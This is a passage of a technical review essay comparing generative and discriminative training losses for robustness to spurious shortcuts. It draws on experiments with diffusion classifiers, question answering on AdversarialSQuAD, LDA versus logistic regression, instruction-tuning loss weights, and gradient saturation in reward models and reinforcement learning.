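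Kasa and colleagues also ran a more closely matched test on synthetic data, in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. They compared a discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, using the same optimiser and stopping rule. The discriminative network had higher worst-group accuracy at every training set size. When they added more noise features, the generative network fell almost to chance, while the discriminative one lost little. The generative network had to model the noise as well as the useful features, which hurt its performance in this task.

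In earlier work from the same company, *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from scratch on nine text datasets. Among 12-layer models, the label-first language model beat the encoder when training examples were scarce, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. With the full datasets, the language model was also more sensitive to damaged text. Its score fell by 10% when about 38% of the words were missing, while the encoder's fell by that much only when about 51% were missing. This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because random damage is different from a misleading shortcut, but it shows that a generative loss doesn't make a classifier robust to everything.

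### Generative training against margin control

Puli and colleagues tested their margin-control losses, which leave the model discriminative, on three of the same benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for one of these losses, spectral decoupling. The models shown were chosen by accuracy averaged over the classes, as Li and colleagues' were.

| Benchmark | From scratch, standard | From scratch, generative | Pretrained, cross-entropy | Pretrained, spectral decoupling |
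|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 67.8 |

The two methods score within a point of each other on Waterbirds and CelebA, but their setups differed too much for this to be evidence that they are equally good. Puli and colleagues started with an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used BERT for the comments. Their cross-entropy baseline scored 69% on Waterbirds, compared with 32% for Li and colleagues' baseline. They also tuned separate settings for each class, while the diffusion models used default settings. Comparing improvements over the baselines doesn't solve the problem, since the model that started at 32% had more room to improve.

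Worst-group accuracy on CelebA also has a ceiling. When Puli and colleagues removed the shortcut by training on equal numbers of photographs from every group, it still reached only 89%. Many of the remaining errors were on photographs labelled with the wrong hair colour.

The comparison does show that a model can become more robust on these datasets without generating its input. Training Li and colleagues' ResNets from scratch with spectral decoupling would show how much of the generative advantage a discriminative loss can match. If that brought the Waterbirds figure close to 79%, generating the image would be an inefficient way to get the same benefit. Margin control takes no longer than ordinary training and adds no computation when classifying a photograph, whereas Li and colleagues describe the computation needed to classify with a diffusion model as "impractically high".

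## When modelling the whole input helps and when it does not

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised researchers working on classification to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". A generative classifier goes against this advice because it first learns to model the whole input.

### Fewer examples, but a worse end point

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that the better choice depends on how much training data there is. The paper compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. Both methods separate two classes with a linear boundary, so they differ only in how they fit it.

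With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it finds the best linear boundary. Naive Bayes finds the boundary that would be right if the features were independent given the label, which they rarely are. But naive Bayes can get close to its own best accuracy with far fewer examples. With n features, it may need a number of examples proportional only to log n, while logistic regression needs a number roughly proportional to n.

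Naive Bayes learns faster because it estimates each feature's frequency separately, by counting. After m examples of a class, the chance that one such estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). Two classes and n features give 2n estimates, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most

4n exp(−2ε²m)

We need about 450 examples per class for 100 features, and about 680 for 10,000, to be 95% sure that every naive Bayes estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. Good estimates don't always guarantee good decisions, but Ng and Jordan proved that they do under certain conditions, such as when a fixed share of the features is informative and the features are independent given the label.

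Their experiments on 15 small datasets mostly followed this pattern. Naive Bayes led at first and logistic regression then caught up, except in a few cases where the dataset was probably too small for it to do so. According to Kasa and colleagues, later work by Xue and Titterington challenged these findings.

Training set size may matter for the evidence on shortcuts too. GQA and the diffusion classifiers both had their largest leads on small training sets.

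Among the 12-layer transformers that Kasa and colleagues trained, the label-first language model's lead also shrank as the data grew. Their 2,835 runs covered five types of classifier, nine datasets, seven training set sizes, three model sizes and three random seeds. In the one-layer networks, however, every method was close to guessing on small training sets, and only the encoder improved much with more data. A generative classifier's advantage on small datasets therefore seems to require a network large enough to model the text.

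### A core feature, a shortcut and noise

Ng and Jordan's result concerns ordinary accuracy. To study shortcuts, Li and colleagues used a task much like Puli and colleagues' linear one, but with a core feature that varies. The label y is again 1 or −1, and each example has three types of feature:

- The core feature is y plus random variation with standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut is By in 90% of examples and −By in the rest.
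- About a thousand noise features vary around zero, whatever the label.

The spread σ determines how consistently the core feature indicates the label. At σ = 0.15, it almost never has the wrong sign.

The discriminative method is logistic regression. The generative one is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The two clouds have different centres, μ₊ and μ₋, but the same shape, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. LDA picks the label whose cloud makes the example more likely. If the classes are equally common, it uses the weights

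w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In this task the features are independent given the label, so with unlimited data each weight is the gap between the two class averages divided by the feature's variance within a class. The core feature's weight is 2/σ². The shortcut's class averages are 0.8B and −0.8B, and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B / 0.36B², or about 4.4/B. Multiplying this weight by the shortcut's value, B, gives a contribution of about 4.4 to the score, however large B is. A maximum-margin classifier, by contrast, favours features with large values.

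At σ = 0.15, an average core feature contributes 88.9, 20 times as much as the shortcut. At σ = 0.6, it contributes only 5.6, and a misleading shortcut nearly cancels it.

The experimental results match this calculation. With σ = 0.15, LDA and logistic regression had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but LDA was about as accurate on minority examples as on majority ones. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

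Li and colleagues attribute both results to generative classifiers' preference for consistent features. These classifiers give less weight to a feature that varies a lot within a class, which protects them only if the core feature is the consistent one.

LDA also exaggerates what the shortcut reveals, because it assumes the shortcut follows a bell curve when it has only two possible values. A shortcut that works 90% of the time should add log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to the score, but LDA adds about twice that. Logistic regression can learn the correct value. The table shows the accuracy each set of weights would give at σ = 0.6 with unlimited training data, calculated from the definitions above.

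| Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| LDA | 96.2% | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression | 97.5% | 84.3% |

LDA is less accurate because its assumption about the data is wrong, a drawback that Ng and Jordan described. But a generative model with no wrong assumptions would also score only 84.3% on the minority examples. It would make the same decisions as logistic regression, since the shortcut is informative in the training data.

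### The same robustness without gradients

LDA doesn't use gradient descent. It computes averages and covariances and then solves a system of equations, so gradients that stay large cannot explain why it ignores the shortcut at σ = 0.15. Saturation may still be part of why logistic regression fails, because fading gradients help steer it towards the maximum margin.

A discriminative loss can produce the same classifier as LDA. Suppose a linear model gives each example a score s and minimises the squared error (y − s)², where the label y is 1 or −1. Although this loss measures only how well the model predicts the label, a standard result in statistics shows that it leads to exactly the same decisions as LDA if the classes are equally common and there are enough examples to invert the covariance matrix. The squared error equals (1 − m)², where m = ys is the margin, so it falls until the margin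 reaches 1 and then rises, like the margin-control losses that Puli and colleagues proposed.

So in this task a model can get the benefit of the generative approach without modelling its input, if its loss stops rewarding ever larger margins. The equivalence doesn't cover the smallest training sets, which had far fewer examples than features. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the result depends on what the software uses instead. Ng and Jordan say that this form of discriminant analysis cannot learn much faster than logistic regression because the inverse is missing, so its success with 16 examples is not a case of the speed advantage they describe.

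### Phase diagrams

Li and colleagues then varied the size of the shortcut and the variance of the noise, with 32 training examples and 1,024 dimensions. They present the results in what they call phase diagrams, which colour each combination according to which method did better on ordinary and on shifted data.

When the noise is strong, LDA usually does better on both types of data, because logistic regression uses the noise to memorise its training examples. When the noise is weak, memorising is harder and logistic regression does better on both. At intermediate noise levels, if the shortcut is strong enough, logistic regression does better on ordinary data and LDA does better on shifted data. The reverse almost never occurs. As σ grows, LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise.

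They also place the five benchmarks in these regions, but based only on which classifier had won on each. Nobody knows how to measure the size of a shortcut in a photograph on this scale, so researchers can't yet use the diagrams to choose a method for a new dataset.

The diagrams also keep the shortcut's reliability at 90%, and a preference for consistency becomes dangerous when the shortcut is more consistent than that. If it works on a fraction r of the training examples, its contribution to LDA's score is

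(2r − 1) / (2r(1 − r))

The shortcut contributes 4.4 at r = 0.9 and 49.5 at r = 0.99. When r is above about 0.994, it contributes more than the core feature does at σ = 0.15, which is 88.9, and LDA would get most minority examples wrong. If the shortcut never fails, its variance is zero and its weight has no limit. A generative model that correctly represented the shortcut's two values would be much safer, because it would add only log 99, or 4.6, at r = 0.99.

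The shortcut never fails in the training sets where GQA had its largest lead, so a preference for consistent features is unlikely to explain that result. GQA's test was also easier than one with a reversed shortcut, because the test passages contain several dates and the shortcut of choosing a date doesn't favour any one of them.

### Detail that has nothing to do with the label

Much of the detail in a photograph of a cat, such as the sofa and the light, is irrelevant to the label, like the bench and the clothes in Asael and colleagues' example. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues measured the effects of modelling such detail, using a type of network that can calculate an image's exact probability.

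Trained with the generative loss alone, their network classified 96.9% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 56.8% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They then used the loss

L = −log p(x | y) / D − log p(y | x)

where D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Dividing by D reduces the weight of the pixels so much that the label matters. Accuracy on the photographs rose to 83.2%, which was still far below the best discriminative networks, and the network became slightly worse at modelling the images. The added term is also an ordinary discriminative loss, so it saturates.

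Digits are easier because the label determines most of the image. If the digit is a 3, the average of all the 3s is a good guess for most pixels. To test this explanation, Fetaya and colleagues placed the digits on backgrounds made from CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still easy to classify, but the images were much harder to model.

With the combined loss, the network still classified 98% of these images correctly, but it could no longer recognise a meaningless image. When the researchers gradually blended two plain digits from different classes, the network nearly always gave some of the blends an unusually low probability. It never did this for blends of CIFAR-10 photographs, and on average it gave them a slightly higher probability than real photographs. The results for digits on photographic backgrounds were similar to those for CIFAR-10. Irrelevant detail had damaged the network's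 ability to detect unusual inputs, which is a different kind of robustness from resisting a shortcut.

Irrelevant detail does less harm when a model is choosing between labels, because much of its effect cancels out. If a model is bad at predicting sofas, it will give a photograph containing one a lower probability under both "cat" and "dog". Li and colleagues found that their diffusion classifier reached 90% accuracy on CelebA, averaged over the two classes, while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws. Its accuracy rose as its loss on new photographs fell. On Waterbirds, accuracy dropped when the model began to overfit and its loss on new photographs increased. Modelling the whole input uses up data and capacity, but it can still improve classification when enough of both are available.

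### Missing words are a different test

To test robustness, Kasa and colleagues trained classifiers on the full datasets, then randomly removed or replaced a growing share of the words in the test texts until a classifier's score had fallen by 10%. The table shows the share at which this happened, averaged over the nine datasets. A higher number means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Removed, 12 layers | Removed, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers |
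|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 51.1% | 47.8% | 32.2% | 37.8% |
| Language model, label first | 37.8% | 46.7% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Language model, label last | 46.7% | 51.1% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Masked language model | 34.4% | 46.7% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 53.3% | 35.6% | 34.4% |

The label-first language model, which most resembles GQA, tolerated less damage than the encoder in all four tests. Text diffusion did best in three of them. It learns by restoring hidden words, from a few to every word in the text, so removing words resembles its training. It also classifies a text by filling in a hidden label, without comparing how probable the words are under each label. Its success is therefore weak evidence for generative classifiers that use Bayes' rule.

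None of these figures measures how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier calls every comment that mentions a certain religion toxic, and a comment mentions it three times. If each word has a 40% chance of being removed, at least one mention survives 94% of the time. The classifier then gives the same answer and looks robust, although it is wrong about every harmless comment that mentions the religion. A classifier that reads the whole sentence might do worse on this test, because losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Removing words at random doesn't reproduce a shift in the data, which leaves the text intact but makes one of the clues misleading.

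Kasa and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their results with those of Li and colleagues. They also cite Stanley, Forkert and Wilms's 2025 study of synthetic brain images among the evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts.

### The cost of an answer

A generative text classifier must process its input once for each label, while a discriminative one processes it only once. With two labels, this adds little time because a computer can run both passes in parallel.

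Diffusion models need far more computation because they also require many noisy copies of each image. For the satellite images, which have 62 classes, Li and colleagues used 100 copies per class and then 400 more for each of the five most likely classes, or about 8,200 runs of the network per image.

*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion classification took 3.72 seconds per image on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, using 501 noisy copies for each of two labels. The best diffusion classifiers reached 86.1% accuracy on chest X-rays and 94.8% on skin lesions, compared with 91.6% and 95.9% for the best discriminative networks. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the comparison shows that the extra computation didn't improve accuracy on ordinary data, but not whether it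 would have improved robustness.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Dropping unlikely labels early.** Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *BiGain*, describe a procedure that tests every label on a few noisy copies, discards the worst and spends the remaining computation on the rest. This saves a lot with a thousand labels but little with two.
- **Merging similar parts of the image.** Existing methods speed up image generation this way, but they blur the edges and textures that a classifier needs. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, one of them cut computation by about 10% and accuracy by 8.1 points, from 81.0%. Liu and colleagues merge mainly the smooth areas, which reduced the loss to 2.7 points. Another of their methods saved 14% of the computation and lost 1.1 points.
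- **Choosing better noise.** *Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with noise learned from a few labelled images. With 16 images per class, learning the noise and classifying with it took about 24% of the time needed to average over five random noises, and accuracy was 3.19% higher.

Even together, these savings would leave a diffusion classifier much slower than a network that needs a single run. In question answering, the number of possible answers can also be enormous. GQA could limit its search to 250 spans because every SQuAD answer appears in the passage. A system that generates free-form answers has no fixed set of spans to search, so it would need another model to propose candidates before it could compare how well each one explains the question.

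## Whether the loss still matters for pretrained language models

Much of the evidence for generative losses comes from models that learned their task from scratch or from small datasets. Current language models learn to predict an enormous amount of text before they are trained to answer questions. On one view, this pretraining and the choice of examples now matter far more than the loss used to train on the final task. Tu and colleagues found that pretraining helps models learn from a few hundred counterexamples, which supports this view, as do later scores on AdversarialSQuAD.

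### AdversarialSQuAD after BERT

BERT learns from ordinary text by predicting hidden words. Researchers then usually fine-tune it on SQuAD with a discriminative loss that scores only the answer's position in the passage.

BERT's reported robustness varies widely. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) gives BERT lower adversarial scores than GQA's, while *QAInfomax* (2019) gives it somewhat higher ones. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher scores for BERT and higher ones still for DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. The table shows F1 scores.

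| Model or reader | Reported by | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Lewis and Fan | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| BERT | *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| BERT, base size | *QAInfomax* | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT, base size | Wu and colleagues | 65.7 | 74.3 |
| DeBERTa, large size | Wu and colleagues | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| People | Jia and Liang | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The three AddSent results for BERT differ by more than 26 points, so small differences between studies mean very little. But DeBERTa scores 39 points higher than GQA on AddSent and 31 points higher on AddOneSent, and it matches or beats the human scores. A model can evidently become robust to these distractors even if its fine-tuning loss saturates.

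Pretraining doesn't guarantee this. In the study with the lowest scores, BERT reached 87.8 F1 on ordinary questions but lost almost 49 points on AddSent, a bigger fall than GQA's. The study's own model, which aligns parts of the question with parts of the passage, scored 50.5 on AddSent despite a lower ordinary score of 84.5. Making a model account for more of the question may therefore help even if the model doesn't generate the question.

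These results suggest that the final stage of training can be discriminative if the earlier stages have taught the model enough. They don't show that losses are unimportant. BERT's pretraining scores words of the input, so a fine-tuned BERT has learned from both kinds of loss, as GQA did.

Training data can have just as large an effect, although the improvement may be narrow. *Power in Numbers* (2024) reports that ELECTRA, another pretrained model, scored 84.2 F1 on passages with one distractor at the end after training on passages of the same form. With two or more distractors at the end, its F1 fell below 35. With distractors at the beginning, its F1 never exceeded 26, and it did worse than a version trained without distractors. It had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence. Training with four or five distractors raised F1 above 75 whenever the distractors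 came at the end, and above 70 on most tests with distractors at the beginning.

Larger language models have not always closed the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares scores on ordinary SQuAD with those on AdversarialSQuAD and Dynabench SQuAD, another adversarial collection, for models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The adversarial scores were substantially lower, and mathematical reasoning showed the same pattern. Because AdversarialSQuAD uses the original SQuAD questions, a lower score there indicates distraction. A lower score on a set with different questions, such as Dynabench SQuAD, could simply mean that those questions are harder. Newer models may be more robust.

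### A pretrained classifier on CelebA

The strongest evidence that pretraining isn't enough comes from image classification. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and fine-tuned it to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They compared it with their diffusion classifier, which they trained from scratch on CelebA except for its image encoder.

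Pretraining helped the ResNet but did not significantly close the gap. The generative classifier still had better worst-group accuracy than expected from a discriminative classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the ResNet had seen far more labelled images. The ImageNet labels were also more informative, since a label from 1,000 classes can provide up to about 10 bits per image, compared with 1 bit for blond or not blond.

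But this pretraining was itself discriminative, because it scored only the ImageNet label. So the result doesn't show whether a network that had first learned to predict whole images would still need a generative loss for hair colour. The comparison covers only one network on one dataset, and Li and colleagues call it preliminary.

Puli and colleagues' results also suggest that the task loss can still matter after pretraining. Their pretrained network did much better on CelebA's worst group with spectral decoupling than with cross-entropy, though both losses were discriminative.

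### Scoring the instruction as well as the response

Pretraining usually computes the loss on every word of a text, whereas instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow requests, usually computes it only on the response. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this is because training on the prompt "wastes gradient signal" and can make the model memorise prompts. Lewis and Fan argue almost the reverse, that the words of the question supply the signal that the answer lacks.

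Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested what happens when the instruction q counts towards the loss along with the response a:

loss = −Σ_t log p(q_t | earlier words of q) − Σ_t log p(a_t | q, earlier words of a)

They left out the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on seven datasets and measured its average score on 18 standard tasks. They also used AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges how often the responses beat an older model's. The table shows four of the datasets.

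| Fine-tuning data | Training examples | 18 tasks, response only | 18 tasks, both scored | AlpacaEval wins, response only | AlpacaEval wins, both scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1% | 32.9% |

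Including the instruction in the loss raised the average on the 18 tasks for all seven datasets, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. But only one fine-tuned model, trained on LIMA with the instruction included, exceeded the 49.3 that Llama 2 averaged before fine-tuning. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from preserving abilities the model already had.

The benefit was greatest when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. On LIMA, scoring the instruction raised the average loss on the training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 nats per token, but lowered the loss on another dataset's responses from 1.32 to 1.17.

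Saturation is more plausible for short responses, which are easier to fit, than for long ones. On LIMA, where responses are long, the loss of 1.37 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25 for each token, so the model was far from confident. On the two Less datasets in the table, where responses are shorter, models trained on the response alone reproduced their training responses much more closely, scoring 69 and 72 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 18 on LIMA. Including the instruction in the loss also improved AlpacaEval results more on these datasets than on LIMA. But over-fitting would explain this pattern too, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure gradients or reliance on shortcuts.

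Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights on the two parts:

loss ∝ λ_p × (loss on the prompt) + λ_r × (loss on the response)

They tried six values of each weight from 0 to 1, leaving out the case where both are zero. With five language models and three datasets, this made 525 fine-tuned models. The usual choice, λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1, never had the best average over five benchmarks. Setting both weights to 1 was best in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights improved on the usual loss by 6.55% on average, but by less than 5% in nine of the 15.

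This is weaker evidence for scoring the prompt than it first appears. The best of 35 models will usually beat any particular one of them, even if the differences are partly luck. When Chatterjee and colleagues looked at each benchmark separately, the best model had a prompt weight above zero in 43 of 75 cases. In the other 32 cases (43%), the best model had a prompt weight of zero, although only 14% of the combinations did.

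In at least 14 of those 32 cases, the winning model's loss counted only the response, with a weight below 1, so it was the usual loss multiplied by a constant. Adam rescales gradients, so it would make almost the same updates with either loss. If the researchers used Adam or a similar optimiser, as is standard, some of the apparent gains must be noise.

They also found that a moderate weight on the response made models more robust to small changes in prompt wording. This is useful, but a model can give the same answer to every rewording and still rely on a shortcut.

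### Why this isn't Lewis and Fan's loss

In the loss that Shi and colleagues used, the model predicts each word of the instruction q before it has seen the response a. The first sum doesn't include a, so it trains the model to estimate p(q). The second sum trains it to estimate p(a | q), but neither sum trains it to estimate p(q | a).

Suppose the instruction is "What colour is the grass?" and the response is "green". When the model predicts "grass", its only context is "What colour is the". It can learn from this that people often ask about grass, but it learns the connection between "grass" and "green" only by predicting the response, where the loss still saturates. Min and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, describing a model of p(x)p(y | x) as "generative but not a channel model".

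Li and colleagues' ablation on CivilComments suggests that the order matters, since scoring the words after the label helped but scoring them before it didn't. To apply Lewis and Fan's idea to a chatbot, developers would have to put the response first in some training examples and train the model to predict the instruction from it. Pretraining may already include some of this, because when a web page gives a fact and then asks a question about it, the model has to predict the question from text that contains the answer.

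### Models that fill in the prompt

Diffusion language models, which learn by restoring hidden tokens, don't have to process text from left to right. They could therefore learn p(q | a) without reordering it, but their usual fine-tuning hides only the response.

Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) show the effect of this choice in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*. They gave two public models, LLaDA and Dream, some worked examples and asked them to fill in hidden text before a mathematics question. In one reported case, LLaDA filled the space with end-of-text markers. Dream's accuracy on the questions fell from 79.3% with the worked examples alone to 54.3% with the text it had filled in.

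During fine-tuning, they then drew a fraction t between 0 and 1 for each example, hid that share of the tokens across the prompt and response, and scored the model on restoring them. A one-token response stays visible in about half of draws, so the model often has to predict prompt tokens from the complete response. For a response of n tokens, the chance that all of them stay visible is about 1/(n + 1), but even part of a response can provide information about the prompt.

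To test the result, they had LLaDA fill in part of a prompt for grading other models' responses, then measured how well its grades agreed with reference grades. On a benchmark of 2,780 examples, the rank correlation was 0.08 for the public model, 0.41 after further training on the response alone, and 0.55 after training on both the prompt and the response. Training on grading data helped even when only the response was hidden, but hiding the prompt as well helped more.

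*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this type of fine-tuning on a much larger scale, in a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The developers hid tokens in both prompts and responses and made 12 passes through about 25 billion tokens. This is closer to Lewis and Fan's loss than ordinary instruction tuning is. However, such a model still answers a question by filling in the response, not by comparing how well different answers predict the question. Neither study tested whether such a model relies less on shortcuts.

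Another recent experiment changed the loss in the opposite way, by leaving out the answer. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), language models give an answer first and justify it afterwards. One version of the training scores both parts, and the other scores only the justification, given the question and the answer. For all three models on all three benchmarks, accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher when only the justification was scored. The data and other settings were the same, so this is good evidence that a model can improve its answers without being trained on them directly. Like GQA, this method makes the model predict text from the answer, but that text is an explanation instead of the question, and the benchmarks weren't designed to expose shortcuts.

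### Choosing what best explains the question

Pretrained models can also use question likelihood at test time. Min and colleagues tried this with prompt tuning, which trains a few extra vectors in front of the text and leaves the language model frozen. With 16 training examples, GPT-2 averaged 61.7% over 11 classification datasets when it scored the text given the label (the noisy-channel method), and 48.4% when it scored the label given the text. Retraining the output layer to predict the label gave 57.7%. In tests on four of the datasets, the methods that predict the label from the text overtook the noisy-channel method when all the training data were available.

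One of their tests resembles GQA's biased subsets. From a set of film reviews with two labels, they removed every training example with one of the labels, so a model could get all the remaining examples right by always giving the same answer. Every method that learned to predict the label scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. The noisy-channel method scored 85.5%, up from 77.1% without training.

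Saturation can explain why the direct methods fail, because a constant answer soon makes the loss tiny, and training then does little to make the model use the review. But the noisy-channel method also has the advantage that it never learns how common each label is and gives the labels equal priors when it classifies a review. These equal priors may provide much of the protection, as in Asael and colleagues' experiments on natural language inference.

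Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*, used the idea to find passages that contain an answer. Mike Lewis, who had proposed GQA with Fan, was one of the researchers. A search system first selects 1,000 passages from more than 21 million. A language model then reads each passage z, followed by the instruction "Please write a question based on this passage", and the system ranks the passages by how well the model predicts the user's question:

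score(z) = (1/|q|) Σ_t log p(q_t | z, earlier words of q)

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question. The method needs no training on questions paired with passages. It gives all passages equal priors, so only the likelihood of the question affects the ranking.

The table shows how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer, averaged over four datasets.

| First search system | Before reranking | After reranking |
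|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| Contriever, trained without labelled questions | 70.0% | 80.1% |
| DPR, trained on labelled questions | 73.3% | 81.5% |

After reranking, Contriever beat DPR's original ranking by almost 7 points, even though neither Contriever nor the language model had trained on labelled pairs for this task. When Sachan and colleagues ranked passages by their probability given the question, the results were worse than without reranking. A likely reason is that a passage of common phrases is easy to predict whatever the question. Dividing by the passage's probability without the question would correct for this, but they didn't do this in the reversed ranking.

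These gains come without any training for the task, so they can't be due to gradients that stay large during such training. They show that question likelihood is useful for comparing candidates, but not that it avoids shortcuts, since a passage might score well merely by repeating words from the question.

### Vanishing gradients in later training

Reward models, which score responses so that another model can learn from the scores, have a loss that saturates in the familiar way. A common version compares a preferred response with a rejected one:

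L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. The gradient shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows. If people usually prefer longer responses, a reward model could build up a large lead just by measuring length. One proposed remedy is to make the reward model keep predicting text as well, which might preserve features from pretraining that help on unfamiliar responses. But if the model predicts a response without knowing which one people preferred, the added loss doesn't connect the words to the preference. It has the same limitation as scoring the instruction before the answer.

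The phrase "no incentive for further learning" applies more exactly in reinforcement learning. Group-relative methods sample several answers to a question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, typically using (r_i − mean) / standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and seven of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of about 0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. If all eight are right, every difference is zero and the reward provides no gradient, however uncertain the model was about each answer. Some training recipes drop such questions to save computation. A model that gets all eight right through a shortcut therefore learns nothing more from that question.

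Work on fine-tuning also uses the term "gradient starvation", but with a different meaning. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that common, easy tokens take up most of the gradient and leave too little for the rare tokens that determine whether reasoning is correct. They cite Pezeshki and colleagues, whose theory was about examples that lose their gradient because the model is already confident.

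Shen and colleagues write that the average gradient is much larger on easy tokens than on hard ones. With cross-entropy, however, the gradient with respect to the logits is smaller on easy tokens once the model has learned them. Easy tokens with a probability of 0.99 would have to be 90 times as common as hard ones with a probability of 0.1 to contribute as much to the total gradient. Easy tokens can still dominate early in training, before the model is confident in them.

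This position paper offers this account as an argument for giving tokens different weights, not as a measurement of saturation. It favours reducing the weight of easy tokens and increasing the weight of hard ones, which is close to the idea behind focal loss.
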